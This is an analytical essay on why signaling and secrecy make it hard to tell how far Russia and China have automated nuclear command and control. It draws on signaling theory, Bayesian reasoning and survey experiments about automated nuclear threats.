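# Nuclear signaling and secrecy as obstacles to knowing how far Russia and China have automated nuclear command

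## What does it mean to automate nuclear command, and why is the public evidence so thin?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. Nuclear powers have automated parts of this work for decades. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far Russia and China have gone, or whether a machine in either country could launch a weapon with no person acting, because much of the evidence comes from governments that want to influence what other governments believe. On 31 July 2025, for example, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, warned Donald Trump of the danger of a "dead hand", "even one that doesn't exist in nature", in the English wording of TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of 'walking dead'* (2025).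 The remark seems to refer to Perimeter, the Soviet-built backup system for ordering retaliation if leaders are cut off, but it gives no information about what Perimeter does and leaves unclear whether Medvedev meant to affirm that it exists.

### Five steps from sensor to target

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, divides NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. These describe the year-round work of a large organisation. For questions about automation, it is more useful to follow a single launch through five different steps: detecting an attack, assessing it, deciding, transmitting the order and guiding the weapon.

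American infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track its course, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The automation at this step is old and fairly uncontroversial. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators, who check it.

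After a flash is detected, someone or something must judge whether an attack is under way. The United States looks for agreement between two sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, and the commander of NORAD, the North American warning organisation, also judges whether the data are valid. Soviet and Russian designers wanted less human involvement. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, lists "maximum automation" of messages among the principles behind the Russian warning network, and reports that the system moves from one threat level to the next automatically. The designers first planned a visual channel so that operators of the warning satellites could assess the situation themselves, but later removed it. They argued that first-rate specialists had written and repeatedly tested the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training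 and is subject to emotion. The operator can still use a separate channel to argue that a warning is mistaken and should not be passed on. This account comes from one specialist, who once served in the Soviet Air Force, but it is specific and concerns a part of the system that Russian officials have had little reason to boast about.

The best-known test of a person at this step came in 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles and the automated alert rated the report at its highest confidence level. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned.

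The next step is the launch decision, the choice to use nuclear weapons, as distinct from what informs it or carries it out. In the United States only the president can make it. In Russia, Ryabikhin writes, three people hold the portable terminals that transmit permission to launch, and permission takes effect when command posts receive codes from at least two of them. In China the top military leaders on the Central Military Commission and the top political leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise use, according to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019).

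Automation has certainly been used to advise leaders at this step. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed to track the balance of forces between the superpowers and to notify Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive strike would stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched what the leadership already feared, and the program's output then strengthened the fear. People still made the decision, but the program influenced what they believed when they made it. Automating the decision itself would mean fixing a rule in advance that releases weapons once sensors report a specified condition, without anyone having to act.

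China's missile force provides the clearest example of automated transmission. By the early 2000s it was using what its own texts call an automated command system. Cunningham, working from officers' textbooks, official histories and military newspapers, describes a network that carries orders from headquarters in Beijing to mobile missile units, lets commanders skip levels in the chain of command, combines intelligence from several sources and shows launch preparations by live video. These functions all presuppose that someone in Beijing has given an order.

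Guiding the weapon is, strictly speaking, outside NC3, because the launch order has already gone out. It is included here because discussions of automated nuclear weapons are often only about guidance. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States took their missiles off their wartime targets, though either country could reportedly retarget its whole force in about ten seconds. Russian missiles reportedly carry a program that automatically restores those targets if a missile leaves its silo without a flight plan. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a missile launched by accident would therefore fly to a real target. The program has no part in the decision to launch.

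The phrase "automated nuclear command" can therefore be accurate about Russia or China and still leave open the most important question, which is whether the system can act without people. A reader who saw the phrase in a headline would probably assume that it can. Kazbek, the Russian network that handles the codes from the portable terminals, is formally described as "automated", but Ryabikhin glosses the word as "computer aided", and the network he describes does nothing until at least two senior officials have acted.

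What counts as NC3 also varies. The Pentagon includes attack monitoring among NC3's functions, while *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists missile early warning and NC3 as separate places where artificial intelligence might enter. A government's promise to keep artificial intelligence out of its NC3 would therefore cover warning satellites under the Pentagon's usage but not under SIPRI's. No one can check a claim about automation unless it specifies which step is automated, and most public claims do not.

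### Who acts last, and when

Reports of Medvedev's post show how loosely people use the terms for automation. *A step towards war* (2025), from the independent Russian outlet Meduza, describes Perimeter as acting automatically. Axios, in *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, calls it an "automated strike system", and StratNews Global calls it "semi-automated". These are different claims, because in a semi-automated system machines perform several steps but a person must still act before launch. Perimeter would fit that description if the former Soviet officers whom Horowitz and colleagues cite are correct, because in their accounts duty officers in a bunker take the last step.

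The value of that last human act depends on the person and on the machine's reputation. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had final authority over every shot, but they still destroyed two friendly aircraft because they trusted their automated radars. Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency of people who rely on a machine to defer to it even when there are signs that it is wrong. Petrov and the Patriot crews both worked in semi-automatic systems. Calling a system semi-automatic means that a human must act, but it doesn't show whether that person would ever refuse.

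Pre-delegation is authority to launch given in advance to subordinates, in case leaders are killed or cut off. It requires no automation, because it only changes who makes the decision. From abroad, it can be hard to distinguish from automatic retaliation, because in both cases missiles are launched after the capital has stopped communicating. A state can also combine the two, so that an officer gains authority to launch only when sensors detect that certain conditions have been met. In 2019, Cunningham found no evidence that Chinese leaders had pre-delegated launch authority, although she thought the difficulty of communicating with submarines at sea might lead them to consider it.

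A second strike is nuclear retaliation with the forces that survive an attack. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. An intercontinental missile needs less than thirty minutes to cross from Russia to the United States, so a state that plans to launch on warning must detect the attack, assess it, decide how to respond and transmit the order within that time. Software that speeds up the other steps gives people more time to decide. Launch on warning also carries the risk of responding to a false alarm, and some Chinese strategists whom Cunningham cites doubt its wisdom for that reason.

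A state that plans to retaliate only after absorbing a nuclear strike has more time, but it has to worry about decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders and breaks enough of the command network to prevent retaliation. Missiles that survive are useless if no valid order can reach them. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman 2026), a study by a former senior Pentagon official, describes this danger as an American fear. Russian and Chinese planners can reason the same way about American missiles, and a backup that works without the leadership is one answer.

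Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect that the less secure a state feels about its second strike, the more risk it will accept from automation to protect it. The argument is plausible, and it gives some reason to look harder at Russia and China than at the United States. But it concerns motives, which are poor evidence of what engineers have built. Insecurity also gives a government stronger reasons to manage what its rivals think, so the public statements of the states most tempted to automate may well need the most careful reading.

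### Why every kind of evidence comes from an interested party

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing a potential attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh anything the attack could gain. The adversary has to believe both that the forces and the command system would survive well enough to strike back and that somebody would actually give the order. The second belief is about resolve, the willingness to carry out a threat despite the consequences. Nobody can photograph or count resolve, so a government can only try to convey it. Because deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, that effort is part of defence policy.

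Nuclear command also has to meet two conflicting demands. Weapons must always be available when the legitimate authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. American officials call this the always/never requirement. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents whom Horowitz and colleagues quote, thinks meeting both demands is effectively impossible. In public, governments tend to emphasize whichever demand suits the occasion, stressing "always" when they threaten certain retaliation and "never" when they promise human control. These statements may be sincere, but they don't fully describe the system.

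Outsiders have roughly four kinds of public evidence to work with, and a state that fears attack has reason to shape each of them.

- Official statements, in doctrine, interviews or posts on Telegram, can make retaliation sound more certain than it is.
- Displays include parades, missile tests and exercises. Edelman recommends that the United States rehearse the survival of its government under nuclear attack and publicise the fact that it does so, because this would reinforce deterrence. The rehearsals would be real, and they would also be theatre for Russian and Chinese planners.
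- Silence protects hardware. Edelman notes that America's rivals know the locations of its fixed alternative command posts and would probably destroy them in a decapitating attack. A government that publishes nothing about its command posts and links spares them that fate if it can, and it hides any weaknesses along with them.
- Promises, such as a pledge that a human being will always decide, can calm a rival who might otherwise strike early for fear of a machine's mistake. They also make the government look responsible.

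American statements about nuclear command are also partly addressed to foreign audiences. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records a 2022 pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and the Biden administration later sought to discuss the same principle with other nuclear states. But much more is public about the American system. The same primer names its radars, satellites and aircraft, cites an estimate of some 250 component systems, and gives a projected cost of $154 billion for the decade from 2025. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines an internal instruction from the command in charge of American nuclear forces, which his institute obtained through a freedom of information request. Budgets, audits and released documents are seldom produced mainly to deter foreign states, so they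 offer some check on what officials choose to announce. Researchers have much less material of this kind from Russia, and less still from China. Even so, Ryabikhin observes that none of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has published its operational plans for using the weapons.

Automation is also harder to observe than missiles are. Satellites can photograph a silo, and analysts can estimate a missile's range from a test flight, but whether a launch network waits for a person's command may depend on a few lines of software that outsiders cannot see. Horowitz and colleagues note that the effects of such automation are hard to demonstrate before a crisis or a war, even for a government that wants to demonstrate them. A government would therefore struggle to prove a true claim about its automation and has little reason to fear being caught in a false one.

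This kind of evidence can be called contaminated because somebody produced or withheld it to influence observers, so its content may not match the facts. A state has strong reason to advertise a fearsome system for automatic retaliation whether that system works, is decaying, or doesn't exist. It also has reason to promise that humans remain firmly in control, whether or not they do. Believing all such statements would be naive, but dismissing them all as bluffs would be equally mistaken, since some threats are accurate. The question is what an outsider can infer about the launch decision from statements and silences meant to deter.

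## When does a statement, or a silence, tell an outsider anything about a weapon system?

Suppose a government announces that its nuclear forces will retaliate automatically if an attack kills its leaders. To learn anything from this, an outsider has to estimate two probabilities: that the government would make the announcement if it were true, and that it would make it if it were false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, uses that ratio to update an estimate:

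odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A statement should not change those odds, however alarming it sounds, if it was equally likely to be made whether the claim is true or false.

### How far a boast should move an estimate

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst starts with a 30% probability that a country's command system can launch without a human decision, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The government then boasts that it has such a system. The analyst thinks a government that had one would boast with probability 0.8. She thinks a government that lacked one would boast with probability 0.6, because it would also like rivals to fear it. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.33. Multiplying her starting odds by this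 ratio gives about 0.57, so her estimate rises only to about 36%.

If governments without such a system made the same boast with a probability of only 0.1, the ratio would be 8 and the estimate would rise to about 77%. A boast can also lower the estimate. A government whose command depends on a few people in vulnerable bunkers may feel a strong need to look invulnerable, while one with a dependable automatic system may see less need to boast. If the probability of a boast is 0.4 with the system and 0.6 without it, the estimate falls to about 22%.

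| Assumption about the government | Boasts if system can launch alone | Boasts if it cannot | Ratio for a boast | Estimate after a boast | Estimate after no boast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts readily either way | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 36% | 18% |
| Rarely bluffs | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 77% | 9% |
| Boasts more when vulnerable | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 22% | 39% |
| Silent whatever the facts | 0 | 0 | none | none | 30% |

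The last column follows from the same assumptions. If a boast from a particular government would be evidence of automation, then the absence of one must be evidence against it, though perhaps weak evidence. It would therefore be an arithmetical mistake for an analyst to become more worried in both cases.

The probabilities are hard to choose because nobody has a record of how often governments with and without automatic launch systems have boasted of having one. Analysts have to rely on judgments about motive, which can support either conclusion. Horowitz and colleagues expect that states may automate launch procedures, "or threaten to automate" them, to gain a coercive advantage. The same insecurity could therefore produce a real system in one country and an empty threat in another. An analyst should also apply the ratio only once per boast, even if ten newspapers report it.

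### Why cheap talk usually fails between rivals

How often a government would boast falsely depends partly on the penalty for a false boast. Cheap talk is a statement that carries the same penalty for its maker whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

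Sobel (2007) describes two general results in *Signaling Games*, a survey of this field. The first is that cheap-talk games always have an equilibrium in which talk conveys nothing. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Here the receiver ignores the message, so the sender has no reason to match it to the facts. Theorists call this babbling, and it can happen even when both sides want to communicate. The second result is that talk can inform only if senders with different private information want different reactions. Job applicants do not meet this condition. They all want the higher wage, whether or not they are able, so if the employer had only their word to go on, they would all claim ability and the employer would learn nothing.

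Governments that want to deter an attack resemble these applicants. A government whose retaliation would fail wants its rivals to hold back at least as much as one whose retaliation is certain. If deterrence were all they wanted, both would be equally likely to boast, and the likelihood ratio for a boast would be 1.

Crawford and Sobel also analyzed the case where interests partly overlap. Let *t*, between 0 and 1, measure how dependable a government's retaliation is, with every value equally likely. The rival wants to choose a level of caution equal to *t*. The government wants the rival to choose slightly more, *t* + *b*, where *b* is the government's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one it prefers. The government cannot credibly report an exact *t*, because it would always gain by exaggerating a little, but it can sometimes convey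 a rough category.

If *b* is 0.1, a government can convey at most whether *t* lies below or above 0.3. A rival who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower range, 0.15, and one who hears "high" chooses the middle of the upper range, 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 would like the rival to choose 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. Governments below 0.3 do better with "low" and those above it with "high". Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message conveys anything.

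Nuclear rivals have some overlapping interests, since a government that frightens its enemy too much may provoke an arms build-up or a pre-emptive strike. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crises in which a threatened state can realign its alliances, arm itself or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. He finds that in such crises, even statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker can affect how adversaries perceive each other's intentions. A threat that risks provoking rearmament or attack may reveal real hostility. But evidence of hostility doesn't show how far a government has automated its launch procedure, since a hostile government could leave the last step to either a person or a computer.

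In the laboratory experiments described in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, subjects conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as the general theory predicts, but their messages were consistently more informative than it predicts. Laboratory subjects are a poor guide to how a general staff behaves, but the finding gives some reason not to assume that statements between rivals are always worthless.

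### What a costly signal can prove

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that a leader can use to try to be believed. A leader can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish him for breaking. The second kind carries no penalty if no challenge comes. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind, meaning that they never send a signal and then give way when challenged. He acknowledges the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models does not seem to hold in every real case.

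Some evidence suggests that people respond to costly signals roughly as the theory predicts. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both tied-hands and sunk-cost signals affected their assessments of resolve. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment costs, which are fixed but fall due later, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad, and reducible costs, which a government pays at once but can offset if it carries out its threat. In Quek's experiments, signals that relied on sunk, tied-hands or installment costs were no more credible than free ones when the cost was low, but much more credible when it was high. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both levels.

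These theories are mainly about resolve. A costly signal reveals something about a machine only if it is more expensive for a government that lacks the machine. If a government builds hardened bunkers, radio links and special rockets for a backup command system, observers can reasonably conclude that the system exists, because few governments would spend that much on a fake. But the system costs about the same whether an officer or software performs the last step, so the spending is almost no evidence of whether it can launch alone (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

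Tying hands does not help much here either. Voters or generals can punish a leader who threatens war and then retreats, but it is hard to see how they could punish one who falsely claims to have an automatic launch system, since the falsehood would probably come out only in a nuclear attack. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible this way. Automating retaliation would be an extreme way to tie hands, but it could deter only rivals who believed the government had done it.

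### Why a state might not offer proof

A government could demonstrate what it has, but Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* why it often prefers not to. Some capabilities, unlike a new tank, depend on secrecy. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the tracking, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

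A capability cannot deter a rival who does not know about it. The rival is likely to disbelieve a bare claim that it exists, but a demonstration may show him how to defeat it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) concludes that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.

Two American decisions from the 1980s illustrate the pattern. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. In the same period, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a secret electronic warfare program called CANOPY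 WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including nuclear ones. According to Green and Long, the United States did not signal this capability because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

Governments can also reveal selectively. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of Green and Long's study, separates the ability to do something from the equipment that does it. A state can show the ability and keep the technical data secret. The United States apparently went further with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false information about how it worked. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also describes states revealing capabilities so that competitors will spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

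Displays of weapons are a poor substitute for technical knowledge. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked more impressive than American ones, though American technology was far superior. Soviet designers piled missiles, guns and antennae on the upper decks, where everyone could see them, while American ships carried missiles inside their hulls.

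For automatic retaliation, these arguments suggest that a prudent government might publicise the system but hide its workings. Knowing that a backup system exists helps an attacker fairly little and may deter him, but he could gain a great deal from knowing which sensors activate it, where its operators sit and which radio channels carry its orders. An outsider would need many of the same details to find out whether a person has to act. A government could have good reason to hide them whether or not its system depends on people.

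### When silence is bad news

One argument in economics, which goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, implies that outsiders should treat silence with suspicion. It assumes that a sender can prove the facts or withhold them, but cannot lie about them. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it. The seller with the best goods will do so to get the best price. Buyers then know that no silent seller has the best goods, so the seller with the next best gains by disclosing too, and so on down to the worst. Only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's goods are the worst.

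A government's silence about its nuclear command is rarely good evidence that it has given control to a machine. That inference assumes the government would disclose reassuring facts if it had any, which is true only under conditions that nuclear command seldom meets.

The first difficulty is proving what a system cannot do. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as her performance but may be unable to prove that she plays no better, because listeners may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a government could in principle prove that its system can send a launch order with nobody acting by letting inspectors watch it happen. If it instead showed them a system that waited for an officer, they could not be sure that the system had no other mode in which it did not wait. Human control is therefore harder to prove than automation, and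 a government that has kept people in control may be unable to reassure outsiders that it has.

Disclosure can also be dangerous. The article *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States had important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces are "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". If so, a government may hide its command arrangements because an attacker could use the information, whether the facts are reassuring or alarming.

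The argument also depends on everyone agreeing which facts are good, as buyers and sellers agree that higher quality is better. In nuclear command, disclosing automatic retaliation would help a government that wants to frighten an attacker but embarrass one that wants to look responsible. Even if silence were an admission of something, outsiders would not know whether the government was hiding a machine with too much power or a backup that did not work.

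Opacity, a sustained policy of not disclosing such matters, is close to what theorists call a pooling equilibrium, in which senders of every type send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it. If a government would be silent in any case, the probability of silence is 1 whether or not its system can launch alone, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%. That silence supports neither the comforting view that people must be in charge nor the opposite view. A change in behaviour can be more informative. When a normally silent government speaks, or a talkative one stops, an outsider can at least ask which facts would have made the change more likely.

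### Existence, activation and human control

Claims about automated retaliation often fail to distinguish whether a system exists, whether it is switched on, and whether a human can stop it. Most of the available evidence concerns whether it exists. A test flight, a photograph of an antenna or a budget line can show that a country has built a backup system, but not what the system does when communications with the capital fail.

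Proof that a backup system exists is only weak evidence that it can launch without a human decision. Suppose, again for illustration, that an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a country has a backup system of some kind, and 30% likely that it has one that can launch without a human decision. If she then receives conclusive proof that a system exists, her 30% estimate rises to 0.30 divided by 0.80, or 37.5%. Further proof of existence cannot raise it more. If she had been 95% sure beforehand that a system existed, conclusive proof would have raised her estimate only from 30% to about 32%. Another official confirmation therefore adds less when the system's existence is already more widely accepted.

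The claim that no human can stop the system is narrower still, so it cannot be more probable than the claim that the system can launch without a human decision. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a human oversees the system as it performs a task, from full autonomy, in which the system works unsupervised for a period. A launch system under supervised autonomy might launch without a human decision unless an officer stopped it.

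Whether a system is switched on is a separate question from whether it exists and how it is controlled. A government might own a fully automatic system and keep it off except in a severe crisis, or keep a human-operated backup on duty all year. A report that a system is "on duty" therefore doesn't show whether anyone has to act before it launches. Because activation can change from one day to the next, evidence about it goes out of date faster than evidence about design. If leaders must switch the system on, they make at least part of the launch decision when they do so, even if nobody acts later.

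Evidence about human control would have to come from design documents, operating procedures, or testimony from people who built or ran the system, preferably people with no stake in how frightening it sounds.

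## Why would a state boast of automatic retaliation, and does the boast work?

A nuclear threat can fail to deter a rival who believes the missiles work. Suppose an attack has destroyed a country's capital. Retaliating would save nobody there and could bring further strikes on the surviving cities. A rival considering such an attack may therefore hope that the remaining commanders would hold their fire, or that nobody would be left to give the order. A government that boasts of automatic retaliation is telling the rival that its missiles will launch even if no commander is willing or able to order it.

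### Giving up the choice

The reasoning behind such a boast dates from the early Cold War, when Thomas Schelling developed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each wants to win but would rather lose than die. While both can steer, neither can convincingly promise to keep going, because swerving will be the better choice at the last moment. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to choose between losing and dying. He swerves, and the first driver wins because he gave up the option of swerving himself.

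Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, tells the same story in *On Escalation* (1965), but adds that the trick works only if the other driver is watching. He had already taken the logic to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), imagining a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if its computer detected a specified provocation, such as several nuclear explosions over the United States. A leader who lost his nerve could not stop it. Kahn rejected the idea, mainly because nobody could control the machine and a single failure would kill everyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built such a machine but has not yet announced it when an attack comes, so it deters nobody.

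The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this reasoning to modern launch systems. They point out that other ways of making a nuclear threat believable, such as public vows, hair-trigger alerts or launch authority for junior officers, still depend on a person who might refuse to fire. A computer runs its program even if the result is suicidal. They concede that automation leaves some human choice, because people design the system, switch it on and may be able to override it.

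Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the preprint of the same research, recounts his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, which makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in before it happens. An automated launch system could work by committing a government to respond, or simply by making disaster more likely for as long as a crisis lasts.

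These two effects can pull against each other. Let *p* be the chance of nuclear use if a rival crosses the line that a government has drawn, and *q* the chance if the rival holds back. Let *D* be the damage the rival would suffer and *G* what it would gain by crossing the line. A rival that weighs only these things holds back when

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *G*

Automation strengthens the threat by raising *p*, the chance of a strike if the rival defies it. But because machines can malfunction, automation also raises *q*, the chance of a strike even if the rival obeys. If *p* goes from 20% to 40% and *q* from 1% to 5%, the difference between them grows from 19 points to 35, and the rival has more reason to obey. If *p* goes from 20% to 30% and *q* from 5% to 15%, the difference stays at 15 points, so everyone is in more danger but the rival has no more reason to obey.

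The value of claiming automation also depends on the threat. Rivals already find it fairly believable that a nuclear state would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own territory, so in that case the claim mainly addresses the worry about decapitation. It can add more when a government threatens nuclear use for gain, for instance to stop others from defending a country it has invaded. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence, because leaders struggle to make threats for other purposes believable.

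### The steering wheel that stays in the car

Kahn's catch, that the other driver must see the discarded steering wheel, is a serious problem for software because an opponent cannot easily see it. Horowitz and colleagues compare a government that automates its launch procedure but cannot prove it to a driver who tears out the wheel and is unable to throw it from the window. He can no longer steer, but his opponent does not know that. On balance, they expect such automation to reduce the government's flexibility and make a crisis less stable.

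A demonstration would not fully solve this problem, because the commitment depends on leaders being unable to switch the system off or countermand it once a crisis has begun. Even if observers saw the computers send a launch order with nobody acting, they would find it as hard to rule out a hidden override as it is to rule out a hidden automatic mode.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more credible through a demonstration, private messages to the target, or public statements that put the leader's reputation at stake. Public statements probably help least, since the leader may never face a penalty for a false claim about a launch system. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) are more doubtful that a state could prove its claim. They think states are highly unlikely to share the source code of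 such a system, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it.

The claim and the machine can therefore exist separately, with different results for the government.

| | Rivals believe the claim | Rivals do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and is on | Stronger threat, with a risk of accidental launch | Risk of accidental launch, with no stronger threat |
| There is no such system | Stronger threat, without that risk | Ordinary deterrence, and perhaps a reputation for lying |

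If a government cared only about the effect on its rivals, and if their beliefs did not depend on whether the system existed, it would usually do better to bluff about having automatic retaliation than to build it. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this incentive to claim the benefits of automation without its risks.

Their beliefs still depend partly on the facts, because spies and intercepted messages may reveal whether a system exists. A government may also want the system for reasons other than deterrence. It may want retaliation to succeed if deterrence fails, or it may want to relieve its own leaders of the pressure to launch early, which is the purpose former Soviet officers gave for the secretly built Perimeter. Horowitz and colleagues add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that it need trust only a few people. A government with these motives could build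 the system without ever announcing it.

### Three experiments on an invasion of Estonia

There is no historical record of governments using automated nuclear threats to coerce each other, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British citizens and politicians. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend.

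In the preprint's design, participants first read an ambiguous threat. In it, Putin publicly warns NATO not to fire missiles or send strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russian radars and satellites could detect either action. He does not mention nuclear weapons.

Participants in the two public surveys then read one of two explicit threats, chosen at random. In both, Putin says that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch the weapon automatically if early-warning sensors detected the NATO action. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed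 this line, and whether Britain should join in. They also asked about the risk of accidental use and, in the public surveys, about defence spending and nuclear disarmament.

Study 1, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British adults, about 400 for each explicit threat. Study 2, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060. The researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real automated system might well include an override. Study 3, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 members of the British Parliament. Each MP read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order, so that the researchers could compare each person's answers across the threats and get more precise results from a small sample.

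Making the threat explicit had a large effect even without automation. After the ambiguous threat, 35% of participants in Study 1 thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Participants also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not ruled out.

The next table gives the additional effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under human control.

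| Effect of automation | Study 1: 800 adults | Study 2: about 1,060 adults | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower, significant |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

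In Study 1, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. But in both groups, between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it.

The MPs were less swayed. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the human-controlled one and 39.1% after the automated one. Automation barely changed what they expected Russia to do, yet it made them less willing to defy it. A nine-point shift in a group of this size is ten or eleven people.

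That combination fits the theory poorly. If automation works by making a threat more believable, belief should rise before willingness falls. In Study 2 belief rose without a clear fall in willingness, and among the MPs willingness fell without a rise in belief. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs, neither of which the experiment tested. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because the system was unfamiliar and nobody could bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes the result less likely to be due to chance, but chance is still possible with so few MPs and such an uneven pattern across the three studies.

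Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might push a target to back down. But in Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and raised the perceived chance of mistaken use by slightly more if NATO did not. In the notation above, *p* and *q* rose by about the same amount. By the participants' average estimates, then, backing down would have reduced the risk no more under the automated threat than under the human-controlled one. Some participants still became less willing to intervene, perhaps because they assumed that Russia would switch the system off once the crisis ended, or because the thought of a computer with nuclear weapons frightened them.

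### What an unconfirmed boast would achieve

The main limit of these experiments is that participants did not have to decide whether to believe Putin. They read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order to the military, and those who read the automated threat also read that the agencies had confirmed the launch system was switched on. The researchers chose this design to compare strong versions of the two threats, and they acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect. But a government that boasts of such a system cannot supply confirmation from its target's own intelligence services, and an unverified claim would probably move people less.

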